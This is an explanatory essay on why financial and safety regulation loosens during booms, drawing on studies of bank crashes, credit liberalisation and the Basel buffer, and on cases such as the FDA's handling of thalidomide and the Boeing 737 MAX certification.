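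In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (2017), Baron and Xiong followed bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured a boom by how much bank lending had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years, and counted a crash whenever a country's bank shares fell by 30% or more in a quarter. To avoid hindsight, they compared each boom only with that country's earlier record.

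The chance of a crash in an average three-year period was 19.3%. It rose by 5.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of additional growth in credit.

Investors who noticed the extra danger would pay less for the shares. Suppose a bank share will be worth 110 next year, or 50 if there is a crash, and investors want an average return of 5%. If the chance of a crash is 5%, the share will be worth 107 on average, so they will pay about 102. If the chance rises to 15%, the average falls to 101 and they should pay only about 96. If they still pay 102, they will lose about 1% on average.

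Bank shareholders seem to have kept paying too much for their shares as credit grew. Baron and Xiong found that each standard deviation of extra credit growth lowered the excess return on bank shares, meaning their return relative to a safe short-term investment, by 11.4 points over the next three years. After the largest expansions, those faster than 95% of the country's earlier record, the predicted excess return was −37.3%. Because these returns are logarithmic, shareholders would have ended up with about 31% less money than the safe investment would have given them.

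The information was public, since banks published annual reports and *The Economist* printed totals for whole banking systems. Faster credit growth predicted much worse returns when bank shares were already expensive relative to their dividends, which fits the idea that caution is weakest when the gains are most visible.

### Neglect or boldness

Average returns below the safe rate on bank shares suggest that shareholders misjudged the risk. Returns that were merely lower than usual could mean that shareholders saw the danger but had grown bolder. Bolder investors need less reward for taking a risk, so they push up share prices, which lowers the average return. But even they should not accept less than the safe rate, because they could earn more on average by taking no risk.

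The evidence for returns below the safe rate is weaker than the average of −37.3% makes it seem. That average comes from 19 observations, several of them from different countries in the same international boom. When Baron and Xiong grouped the large expansions into 19 separate historical episodes, the average was −18.0%. For 1950–2003, which leaves out the Great Depression and the crisis of 2008, it was −17.4%. Both results are borderline statistically significant.

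Bank shares also beat the safe investment in seven of the 19 episodes. Two Korean episodes in the 1990s account for more than half of the total loss. The average for the other 17 is about −8%, which could easily be chance. Dropping the two worst cases is a harsh test, but it shows how much the argument against boldness depends on a few disasters. The finding that shareholders received no extra reward for the extra crash risk is much more secure.

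Other research that Baron and Xiong cite helps to separate misjudgement from bad incentives. During the American housing boom, people who worked in mortgage securitisation bought second homes more aggressively than comparable groups did, and lost more as a result. They probably would not have done so if they had expected a crash. The leading investment banks considered a fall in house prices but gave it too low a probability, whereas investors in the theory of neglected risk leave such a risk out altogether.

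If shareholders misjudge the danger too, making bankers more answerable to them will not prevent crises. Nor will share prices give regulators much warning.

### Rules in ten booms

Regulation is procyclical when rules and supervision loosen in booms and tighten after crashes. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, looked for this pattern in ten famous financial crises, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash that began in 2008. He found it in nearly all of them.

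| Boom | During or shortly before the boom | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1820s | Parliament repealed a century-old limit on new companies | New banking law in 1826 |
| Sweden, 1980s | The authorities removed ceilings on bank lending | Liberalisation continued, with closer oversight |
| United States, 1990s | Congress made it harder to sue for securities fraud | Stricter auditing rules in 2002 |
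| United States, 2000s | Federal regulators exempted national banks from state laws on predatory loans | Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 |
| Ireland, 2000s | The government promoted "light-touch" regulation | More intrusive supervision |
| Spain, 2000s | Regional politicians controlled savings banks and the zoning of land | Parliament barred elected officials from running savings banks |

Parliament passed the Bubble Act, the British limit in the first row, in June 1720, while share prices were still booming. The Act required new joint-stock companies to get Parliament's approval. The South Sea Company had pushed for the law to stop rival companies from competing for investors' money, so its passage is weak evidence of caution during a boom. In June 1825, at the height of the next bubble, members of Parliament with stakes in new companies helped to repeal it. By the end of 1826, almost 10% of English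 banks had failed.

Sweden fits the pattern least well. It loosened its rules, lending soared, office prices in Stockholm quadrupled in ten years, and banks' loan losses reached 12% of GDP. But the government did not then impose many new restrictions. Dagher suggests that Sweden's strong institutions and low corruption had kept supervision from weakening during the boom, so there was less to fix. He also blames an unsustainable exchange rate for much of the crash.

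Some of the other cases fit less neatly than the summary implies. South Korea loosened its rules in 1993 because growth had slowed from 8–9% a year to just over 5%, and the boom came afterwards, so rising profits were not what made the government less cautious. Britain responded to the crash with a law in 1826, but the law allowed larger banks to form outside London, which was hardly a tightening. Parliament thought that banks with more capital would be safer.

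The bigger problem, as with the European collections of ignored warnings, is that Dagher studied only crises, most of them from an existing list of the ten biggest financial bubbles, so any boom that regulators calmed in time is missing. He also relies heavily on scholars who already knew how each boom had ended when they judged whether supervision had been lax. Figures on regulators' budgets don't depend on hindsight, but they are hard to interpret. The American securities regulator's budget stopped growing during the late 1990s boom, which fits the pattern. But Ireland's central bank spent more and more on staff during the country's boom, while the government told those staff to interfere less.

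### Popular governments

A government may see that a boom is dangerous and still prefer not to stop it. *Political Booms, Financial Crises* (Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch, 2014) describes a model in which voters enjoy a boom but cannot tell whether better productivity or speculation is behind it. A government that restrains a speculative boom reveals that the prosperity it was taking credit for was unsound. If it does nothing, it stays popular and hopes the crash never comes. New or little-trusted governments gain the most from this gamble because voters' opinions of them can still improve a great deal.

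This explanation differs from the view that those who profit block restraint, because voters reward the government for leaving the boom alone even without lobbying.

Herrera and colleagues tested the idea with data from more than 60 countries since 1984. In emerging economies, a typical three-year rise in a government's popularity raised the yearly chance of a banking crisis from 3.7% to 8.3%. Rapid credit growth was a reliable warning sign there only if the government's popularity had held steady or risen. The pattern did not hold in rich countries, where governments had on average lost support before major crises, including those of 2007–08. So the idea might explain the Asian crisis of 1997, but it does not explain why American politicians let the mortgage boom continue.

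The measure of popularity is also rough, because it is a risk-rating firm's score that combines popular support with the government's unity and its strength in the legislature. Herrera and colleagues found that the score tracked opinion polls closely in the United States but less closely in Germany.

### What happens after rules loosen

To answer the objection that Dagher sampled only crises, researchers need a record of rule changes that includes those not followed by a crisis. Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026) compiled one for 18 advanced economies between 1946 and 2020 in *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each country's bank rules in every year, and found 279 loosenings and 107 tightenings. Since governments loosened rules more than twice as often as they tightened them, a historian could find a recent loosening before many booms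 even if the two were unrelated.

Nine of the questions concern rules that directly limit lending, such as ceilings on credit, controls on interest rates and barriers to new banks. When a country loosened one of these, private credit grew by about 3.5% more over the next five years. GDP per head was about 0.74% higher after three years but had returned to its earlier path by the eighth year. By then the chance that a crisis had occurred was about 10 percentage points higher. Crises began in 1.9% of the years in the sample, which implies a chance of about 14% over eight years. One such change would raise that to roughly 24%. Loosening the other twelve kinds of rule had little effect on GDP or crises.

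Governments might loosen rules because they already expect a boom, so the early growth may not result from the looser rules. They are much less likely to loosen rules because they expect a crisis several years later. Britain went from loosening to boom to crisis within three years. It abolished its credit controls in September 1971, lending and property prices soared, and by late 1973 the country had a banking crisis and the government was bringing controls back.

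However, the long record does not show governments relaxing the rules in every boom. They kept tight limits on lending through most of the 1950s and 1960s, when their economies were growing quickly, and none of the 18 countries had a systemic banking crisis before 1974. Nearly all of them loosened the limits from the 1970s onwards. The earlier limits seriously weaken the claim that visible benefits prevent restraint, although governments often had reasons for them other than fear of a crash. Sweden, for example, held down interest rates partly to finance housing. The yes-or-no questions also would not capture cases where a regulator kept the rules but stopped enforcing them.

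Grimm and colleagues then asked whether the early growth is worth the later danger. The answer depends on how much people dislike risk, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. Suppose a coin toss will set someone's income for the year at either $50,000 or $100,000. A person with a coefficient of 0 would consider the coin toss as good as a guaranteed $75,000, the average of the two outcomes. The guaranteed amount falls to $70,700 with a coefficient of 1, $63,200 with a coefficient of 3, and about $55,800 with a coefficient of 7.2, which is not much more than the worst outcome.

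By one estimate, loosening a lending rule makes people better off over the following 15 years if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 7.2. Experiments and most models of the whole economy put the coefficient between 1 and 3, so by this estimate most people should accept the extra crises that come with looser lending. Models of financial markets often use higher values, sometimes above 7.2, because with lower values they cannot account for the high returns investors demand on shares.

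This is good evidence that going ahead can be reasonable even when the danger is real. But the gain is small, about a third of a percent of consumption each year for someone with a coefficient of 1. The calculation also treats a whole country as one person who bears the average loss. In a real crisis, some people lose their jobs and homes while others lose very little, and accounting for that would probably make loosening look less attractive.

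### The warnings of Brooksley Born and Raghuram Rajan

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the American regulator of futures markets, asked for public comments on whether to regulate privately traded derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. According to Dagher, the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, objected that oversight by her agency would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and the head of the securities regulator also opposed her.

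That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge positions in derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged for its creditors to rescue it. Born had feared this kind of trouble, but in October Congress barred her agency for several months from writing new rules. She left in 1999. In December 2000, after lobbying by the industry, Congress exempted most of these contracts from her former agency's oversight. Technology shares had been falling for nine months by then, but that slump did not restore caution about derivatives.

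Rubin's concern had some basis, since legal doubts about existing contracts could have caused immediate losses. But Born had only asked for comments. In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue largely because it had sold derivatives that insured mortgage securities.

In 2005 Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at Jackson Hole. He argued that fund managers and bankers earned more if they beat their rivals, which encouraged them to take risks that made a little money in most years and lost a great deal in a rare bad one. They also had reason to copy each other, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else is seldom blamed. Rajan feared that if one of these rare losses occurred, banks might stop trusting and lending to one another, as they began to do in August 2007.

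The audience was mostly hostile. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied that new financial products had made the system more robust by spreading risk. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, was one of the few who defended Rajan.

Lobbying helps explain why Congress exempted derivatives, but it explains less well the response to Rajan at Jackson Hole, because the central bankers there weren't selling derivatives. Recessions had been mild for two decades, and they had reasons to think modern finance had helped. But Rajan was describing a tail risk, a small chance of a severe loss, and the record would have looked just as good with that risk present.

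Both warnings are famous because they proved right. In December 1996 Greenspan himself asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. Prices kept rising for more than three years, and anyone who had acted on his warning would have looked foolish for years. Even at its 2002 low, the main American share index was above its level on the day he spoke.

### The case for cleaning up afterwards

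In 2002 Greenspan argued that central banks should not use interest rates to fight booms, because they could not reliably identify a bubble until it burst, and rates high enough to stop one would harm the whole economy. He thought it better to wait for the crash and then cut rates quickly. The collapse of technology shares seemed to prove him right, because although it destroyed about $5 trillion of wealth, it left the banks unharmed and led to only a short recession.

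Whether he was right depends on how much a crisis costs and how far raising interest rates can reduce the risk of one. Suppose a boom has a 30% chance of ending in a crisis, and higher rates would cut this to 20% at a cost of 2% of a year's GDP. Higher rates would save 1% of GDP on average if a crisis costs 10%, which is less than they cost, but 4% if a crisis costs 40%, which makes them worthwhile. The case for acting early is weakest on prediction. In Baron and Xiong's data, credit growth accounts for only about 13% of the variation in bank returns over three years, and they concede that this makes it hard to act sharply at the right time.

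The strongest objection is that booms in lending differ from booms in shares. The people who lost money on technology shares were mostly well off and had not borrowed to buy them. When a lending boom ends, households still owe their mortgages, even if the banks are rescued. Sufi and Taylor attribute the damage both to the crisis and to the imbalances that came before it. Greenspan's critics were not relying only on hindsight. Bordo (2017) notes that officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, were already worried in 2002 and 2003 that low interest rates could feed a credit boom and end in a serious crisis.

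The promise of a rescue can also encourage the risk-taking that makes a rescue necessary. And the doctrine concerned interest rates, which affect every borrower. It did not justify leaving risky mortgages or derivatives unregulated, since rules could target those risks directly.

A successful clean-up may also weaken the pressure for new limits. Dagher used surveys of bank rules in many countries and found that governments tightened the rules more after crises that had cost taxpayers more. If governments usually act because of a disaster, a central bank that keeps the disaster small may leave the underlying risk in place.

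### American bank rules up to 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the capital that American banks must hold to absorb losses, and created an agency to protect borrowers. In February 2017, nine days after the Dow Jones Industrial Average first passed 20,000, President Trump ordered a review of financial regulation. Dagher reported in 2018 that the Senate had voted to ease the rules for small and mid-sized banks. The bill soon became law and freed many banks with assets below $250 billion from the strictest supervision.

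One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision. The government protected all the bank's depositors, and the panic soon passed. That July, regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against the plan, and the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered a much smaller increase. Regulators had adopted neither version when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

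Regulators then began loosening oversight. In November 2025, with share prices near record highs, they approved a rule that, from April 2026, reduced the capital the largest banks must hold against their total assets. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. According to Grimm and colleagues, American authorities hope deregulation will lead to $2.6 trillion of additional lending, while European regulators are more wary.

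The timing fits Dagher's pattern, but the estimate that loosening a lending rule adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a crisis does not apply directly to capital requirements. Grimm and colleagues did not count these among the nine rules that directly limit lending. They also recorded only whether a country had capital requirements, so a government could halve them without changing the country's score.

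## Which rules have stayed in force during booms

Rules that governments write after a crash often do not survive the next boom, as Dagher found in finance. Other rules have lasted for decades while the industries they limit grew rich. A rule counts as lasting caution here if it was in force during a boom, cost somebody money, and was neither repealed nor weakened until it had little effect. The cost matters because a limit that nobody wants to exceed would survive a boom anyway. Enforcement matters too, because a rule can remain law with little effect, as Britain's 1931 asbestos rules did for decades.

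Drug approval, aircraft certification, bank buffers, rules for saving windfalls, and liability have all been through booms. Because these are well-known designs rather than a random sample, their records can show that lasting caution is possible but not how common it is.

### Drug approval

Pre-market approval bars anyone from selling a product until an authority has accepted the evidence that it is safe. The United States adopted a weak form of this rule for medicines in 1938, a year after a syrup made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. A company had to send its safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it could start selling after 60 days if the agency did not object.

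In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it (Clarke, *50 Years*). The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA. She judged the safety data incomplete, and each time she told the company so, the FDA's 60-day review period restarted. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months, and she asked for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. The company pressed her and her superiors about 50 times. It still had no good evidence that the drug was safe for a fetus in November, when a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

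Thalidomide deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The United States had about 17 such births. Some of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others had received samples from doctors, because the law let companies give doctors unapproved drugs to try on patients.

The company had to prove that thalidomide was safe and could not, so Kelsey could hold up its approval before she knew that it harmed babies. But the 60-day limit made the outcome depend on one official's persistence. If she had let the first deadline pass, thalidomide could have gone on sale before the end of 1960.

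Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten the law, starting from complaints about drug prices, but industry lobbying had blocked him, Capital & Main reports. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page, and Congress passed his bill within three months. From then on, a new drug needed the FDA's explicit approval and could no longer be sold just because the agency hadn't objected. Makers also had to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's bill largely addressed a different problem, and it passed because it was ready when the scandal broke.

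The 1962 law has lasted more than sixty years, while American drug sales have grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It costs companies a great deal because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Congress and the FDA have added faster routes to approval, which have sometimes weakened the standard. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts, and the drug's maker discontinued it in 2024. In June 2025 the agency began offering selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Still, no company can sell a new drug without approval, so this rule passes the test more clearly than any of the others.

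The 1962 law has had drawbacks for patients too. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He concluded that patients lost more from missing or late drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The number had already started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, so the law probably caused only part of the drop.

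### Aircraft certification and crash investigation

The United States has certified aircraft since the 1920s, partly because the industry asked for it after crashes frightened passengers and investors. A maker must show through analysis and tests that a new design meets published standards. For large airliners, any failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. A failure that just met this standard would occur about once in 67 years in a fleet that flies 15 million hours a year.

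When an airliner crashes, a body separate from the regulator investigates the cause. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which neither writes the safety rules nor certifies aircraft, and has been independent of the transport department since 1975. It cannot order changes, but it publishes its findings, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, so neither the maker nor its home regulator controls the evidence, as the makers of leaded petrol did for forty years.

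Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that airline passengers' risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, while air travel grew enormously. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the decline. Airlines also have an unusually direct interest in safety, because crashes are highly visible and scare customers away.

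Even so, a boom weakened the rule. In 2010 Airbus launched a more efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, a new version of an old design that airlines' existing pilots could fly with little retraining. It won about 5,000 orders. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor.

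The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking because it had too few engineers. Under a system introduced in the 2000s, Boeing chose and managed those employees itself. Late in the 737 MAX's development, Boeing made the flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018 Congress passed a law encouraging more such delegation. Less than four weeks later, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a correction the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so two days later, after most other countries.

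Boeing had needed a certificate throughout, so the rule never changed on paper, but the checking had passed to people who worked for Boeing, which was in a hurry. The investigators and foreign regulators kept more of their independence, and the foreign regulators acted without waiting for the FAA. Congress tightened the system in 2020, and the FAA took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, after a review of Boeing's production quality, the FAA began letting the company do some of those inspections again, in alternate weeks.

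### Spain's provisions for future losses

Banks usually set money aside for a bad loan only once the borrower is in trouble. Few borrowers are in trouble during a boom, so profits look large and banks lend more. In July 2000, with lending growing by about 15% a year, the Bank of Spain made banks set money aside for losses that had not yet appeared. This was a countercyclical rule, meaning one that demands more caution as a boom grows. Alberola, Trucharte and Vega (2011), in *Central Banks and Macroprudential Policy*, give the basic formula used from 2005:

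general provision = α × growth in loans + β × total loans − specific provisions

Specific provisions are the amounts set aside during the year for loans already known to be bad. For loans to small companies, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%.

Suppose a bank's loans of this kind grow by €15 billion in a good year, to €100 billion, and it sets aside only €0.1 billion for bad loans. Under the formula, it must also put €0.82 billion into a fund (0.27 + 0.65 − 0.1). The next year its loans shrink by €5 billion and bad loans require €2.5 billion. The formula now gives about −€1.97 billion, so the bank can withdraw that much from its fund to cover most of the cost. But the rules capped the fund at 125% of α times total loans, or €2.25 billion for this bank at its peak, so a second year of such losses would have emptied it however long the boom had lasted.

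The rule cost banks 15–20% of their profits before provisions in the boom years, according to Trucharte and Saurina's *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*. Spanish banks complained that their foreign competitors paid nothing similar, and international accounting bodies objected that the fund smoothed profits and hid banks' true condition. By 2004 the authorities also wondered whether the fund was growing too large. They lowered its limits, which released €14 billion, although banks had to keep the money as reserves rather than pay it out. Lending growth then sped up to about 25% a year. Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero (2012), in *Dynamic provisioning*, describe the change as a "lack of faith" in the system. They worked for BBVA, one of the banks that bore the cost, which makes their regret more persuasive.

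The fund reached almost €26 billion at the end of 2007. Between 2008 and late 2014, Spanish banks had to recognise about €290 billion of losses, or 17.1% of the credit outstanding when the crisis began, according to Romero and Sola (2015), in *The decline in loan-loss provisions*. The fund was equal to about 9% of those losses. The rule's designers had simulated a four-year boom in which lending grew by 13% a year, increasing total lending by 63%. The actual boom lasted eight years, with average growth of 16% a year, and total lending more than tripled.

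A higher rate could not have closed the gap, because if the rule cost at least 15% of profits, a fund eleven times as large would have cost more than the banks' entire profits. Covering losses on that scale would have required limits on the lending itself.

The rule did little to slow lending. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, compared loans to the same firm from different banks. When the rule began, banks facing larger provisions cut their lending more, but within three quarters the firms had found credit elsewhere. The fund was much more useful in the crisis. If a firm's banks had built up extra provisions worth one percent of their assets beforehand, the firm's credit grew by about 10 percentage points more and its workforce by 2.7 points more.

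The fund may also have helped Spain ignore its problem. Real Instituto Elcano's *Spanish financial crisis* (2021) argues that the banks' early resilience led to complacency, and officials first treated the banks as short of cash when many were short of capital. Spain's provisions stayed in force through a huge boom and cost banks real money, but the authorities loosened them halfway through.

### The Basel buffer

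After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, designed a similar rule for bank capital. The countercyclical capital buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. To set it, national authorities start with how far the ratio of private credit to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until this gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to its maximum when the gap reaches 10 points.

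If a country's credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, which gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, would need another €2.5 billion of capital. If 40% of its lending were in a country with no buffer, it would need only €1.5 billion. Foreign banks must meet the same requirement on their loans in the country, which removes one reason to fear that caution will drive business to competitors. Authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase but can cut the buffer at once. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and similar payouts but can keep lending.

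The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) treats the formula as only a guide and tells authorities to use their judgement, because the guide "does not always work well". An automatic trigger can activate at the wrong time. Peru tied its version to average economic growth over the previous 30 months, and it first switched on in November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. Relying on judgement is also difficult, because an official must announce in the middle of a boom that it has become dangerous.

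Many officials have preferred not to raise the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that regulators can require banks to hold during credit booms. By the end of 2019, only 15 of 33 countries had announced a buffer above zero, and the Federal Reserve kept the US buffer at zero throughout the long expansion of the 2010s. Most countries that had built up a buffer released it when Covid arrived.

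Since then many authorities have decided to require a buffer in ordinary times, before any signs of a boom. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge "positive neutral" approach to countercyclical capital buffers* counts 17 countries in the European Economic Area that do this. The approach is probably easier to defend politically, but authorities using it generally do not expect it to raise the requirement at the peak of a boom, so their buffer is closer to a permanent cushion than to a rule that tightens as lending grows. The Philippines adopted the approach in 2026 together with a phased cut in another capital requirement, according to RegAlert (2026), so some of its new buffer may replace capital that banks already had to hold.

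A few countries still raise the buffer because lending is strong. The Czech central bank will increase its rate to 1.5% in July 2027, citing rapid lending and rising debt and house prices, as Jyotsna V reports in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*. India's central bank decided in May 2026 that it did not need to activate its buffer. The Basel rule has survived, but in many countries it has never cost banks anything during a boom. Even at its maximum, the buffer would be only about twice the size of Spain's fund, relative to risk-weighted assets.

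### Saving windfalls in Norway and Chile

Norway and Chile have rules that stop their governments from spending a sudden rise in income from oil or copper. These rules restrain spending rather than a technology, and Norway has kept pumping oil while Chile has kept mining copper. The rules are still relevant because a government with extra money is under strong pressure to spend it.

Norway puts the state's oil income into a fund. Since 2001 its governments have followed a guideline to spend, on average, only the fund's expected real return, which they first put at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. In 2022, when gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, the state's oil and gas income was about 1,300 billion kroner. Under the guideline, that income lets governments spend only about 39 billion kroner more a year, but indefinitely. They may spend more than 3% of the fund in a recession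 and are supposed to spend less in good years. The guideline has stayed in force through several changes of government, although spending has risen greatly because the fund has grown so much.

Chile's rule, also from 2001, requires the government to budget as if copper were selling at its long-run price. Suppose the state earns $2,000 a tonne at that price and $5,000 at the current one. If it sells 1.5 million tonnes, it can spend $3 billion and must save $4.5 billion. A committee of outside experts estimates the long-run price, because finance ministers would be tempted to declare that a high price was permanent. During the copper boom of the 2000s the government saved about $20 billion in one of its funds, and protesters burned an effigy of the finance minister, Andrés Velasco. He became popular the following year, when the savings paid for tax cuts and public works during the global recession.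 Later governments lowered the budget-balance target and often missed it, so Chile's rule has lasted less well than Norway's.

Unlike most cautious policies, Norway's lets people watch their savings grow, which may give it an advantage. The fund's managers show its market value on their website, updated every few seconds.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under liability rules, a firm can sell a product without advance approval but must pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. Suppose a factory could cause an accident costing $200 million, and spending $5 million on safety would cut the chance from 5% to 1%. The spending reduces the average accident loss by $8 million, so a firm that expects to pay for the whole accident will make the investment.

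If the firm has only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so safety is worth only $2 million to it (4% of $50 million) and it will not spend the $5 million. Delay has a similar effect. If the harm takes thirty years to appear and the firm discounts future costs at 8% a year, a $200 million payment counts as about $20 million today, and avoiding 4% of that is worth $0.8 million. The managers will probably have retired by then, and the victims may struggle to prove which product made them ill.

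Compulsory insurance can solve the problem of small firms. An insurer that covers the full $200 million should charge about $8 million less for the safer factory, provided it can check that the equipment is there. Insurers have inspected steam boilers for this reason since the nineteenth century. Oil tankers are a more recent success. Governments agreed in 1969 to make tanker owners insure against spills, two years after a large spill off Cornwall. Spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s, although the trade grew. Double hulls and better navigation explain part of the decline. Liability for a spill is also relatively easy to assign, because the spill appears at once and investigators can usually trace it to a ship.

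Asbestos had neither of these features. An American appeals court first upheld the makers' liability to an insulation worker in 1973, after many victims had already breathed the dust. In 1982 Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy. The trust that took over its debts to victims later had to cut its payments to about a tenth of the value of each claim. Insurers had sold many of the relevant policies decades earlier without pricing in the danger, so insurance did not solve the problem. Claims for asbestos and pollution helped push the insurance market Lloyd's of London into losses of about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992.

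For some dangers, no insurer can cover the worst case. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion after an accident. The Fukushima accident has cost roughly ten times as much. The law caps operators' liability at roughly the $16 billion level, and in 2024 Congress extended the law for 40 years. The cap keeps the industry in business but gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents, so the public has to rely on safety licensing. Liability can also shrink in a boom, as it did in the 1990s when Congress made it harder to sue for securities fraud.

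### What makes a rule last

| Rule | What sets it off | Who must make the case | Does the decider share the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Any new drug | The maker | Mostly no |
| Aircraft certification | Any new design | The maker | Yes, where the maker's staff do the checking |
| Spain's provisions | A formula | Whoever wants to loosen it | No |
| Basel buffer | An official's judgement | The official | No |
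| Norway's and Chile's savings | A formula | Whoever wants to spend more | Yes, but outside experts set Chile's copper price |
| Liability | Harm that has already happened | Usually the victim | No |

The rules that held best take effect without anyone having to declare an emergency. Drug companies must submit to review even when the economy is strong, and Norway's finance minister does not have to persuade voters each year that oil money is dangerous. Under the Basel buffer, an official usually has to argue that a boom is dangerous, and the record is weaker. But a government can still change a formula written in advance, as Spain did.

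The burden of proof also affects what happens when the evidence is thin. In 1960 the FDA was able to keep thalidomide off the American market because it could refuse a drug for lack of evidence. No federal agency could refuse a fuel, so leaded petrol went back on sale in 1926 even though its safety was also uncertain.

Whether a rule stays in force during a boom depends heavily on what happens to officials who make mistakes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of Korzekwa's review, points out that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it would save a net 850 lives on average, so the FDA should approve it. But if an official expects only a twentieth as much credit for each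 life saved as blame for each death, approval brings her 45 units of credit (900 ÷ 20) and 50 of blame, so she refuses. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide won her a medal from President Kennedy, but few officials win one for approving a drug quickly.

Bank supervisors face nearly the reverse. Bankers and borrowers complain at once when supervisors tighten a rule, but the crash that follows from leaving it loose may come after those supervisors have left, and nobody can trace it to a single decision. This may explain why drug approval has survived booms better than bank rules have, even though both protect the public from risks that companies would like to take.

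Drug regulators' incentives can also change. By the late 1980s thousands of Americans with AIDS were dying while they waited for treatments, and in October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency introduced faster procedures within days. The people whom delay might kill had become visible and organised. If the official in the example expected a tenth as much credit for a life saved as blame for a death, she would approve the drug, because approval would bring 90 units of credit and 50 of blame.

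### Rules that began with a disaster

Most of these rules followed a disaster, as the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the tanker insurance rules and the Basel buffer did. This seems to support the original claim. Spain's provisions are a clear exception, because the central bank introduced them in the middle of a lending boom, with no recent banking crisis. Norway and Chile also adopted their savings rules without a recent disaster. The specialists who designed the rules in these three countries worked in central banks and finance ministries and could remember earlier booms that had ended badly.

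A rule adopted after one disaster can still prevent the next. The law of 1938 already covered every new drug, so Congress did not have to act to restrain thalidomide in 1960. The company needed permission before it had American customers, factories and profits to defend. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol could speed up its cuts without negotiating a new treaty.

However, legislatures often exempt products already on sale from rules of this kind. When Congress introduced checks on new industrial chemicals in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing ones, including asbestos, stay on the market without a safety review. A technology unlike anything before it may also fall outside existing laws, as leaded petrol did.

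### Rules that are too strict

The features that protect a rule from lobbying also make it hard to correct if it is a bad one. Officials who get no credit for benefits may keep refusing useful products for decades, and the people who lose out may never know. Nuclear power and Covid vaccine trials may be examples. Liability can also be excessive. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over whooping cough vaccine had driven most American makers out of the market, though the disease was far more dangerous than the vaccine. Congress replaced most of the lawsuits with a compensation fund in 1986.

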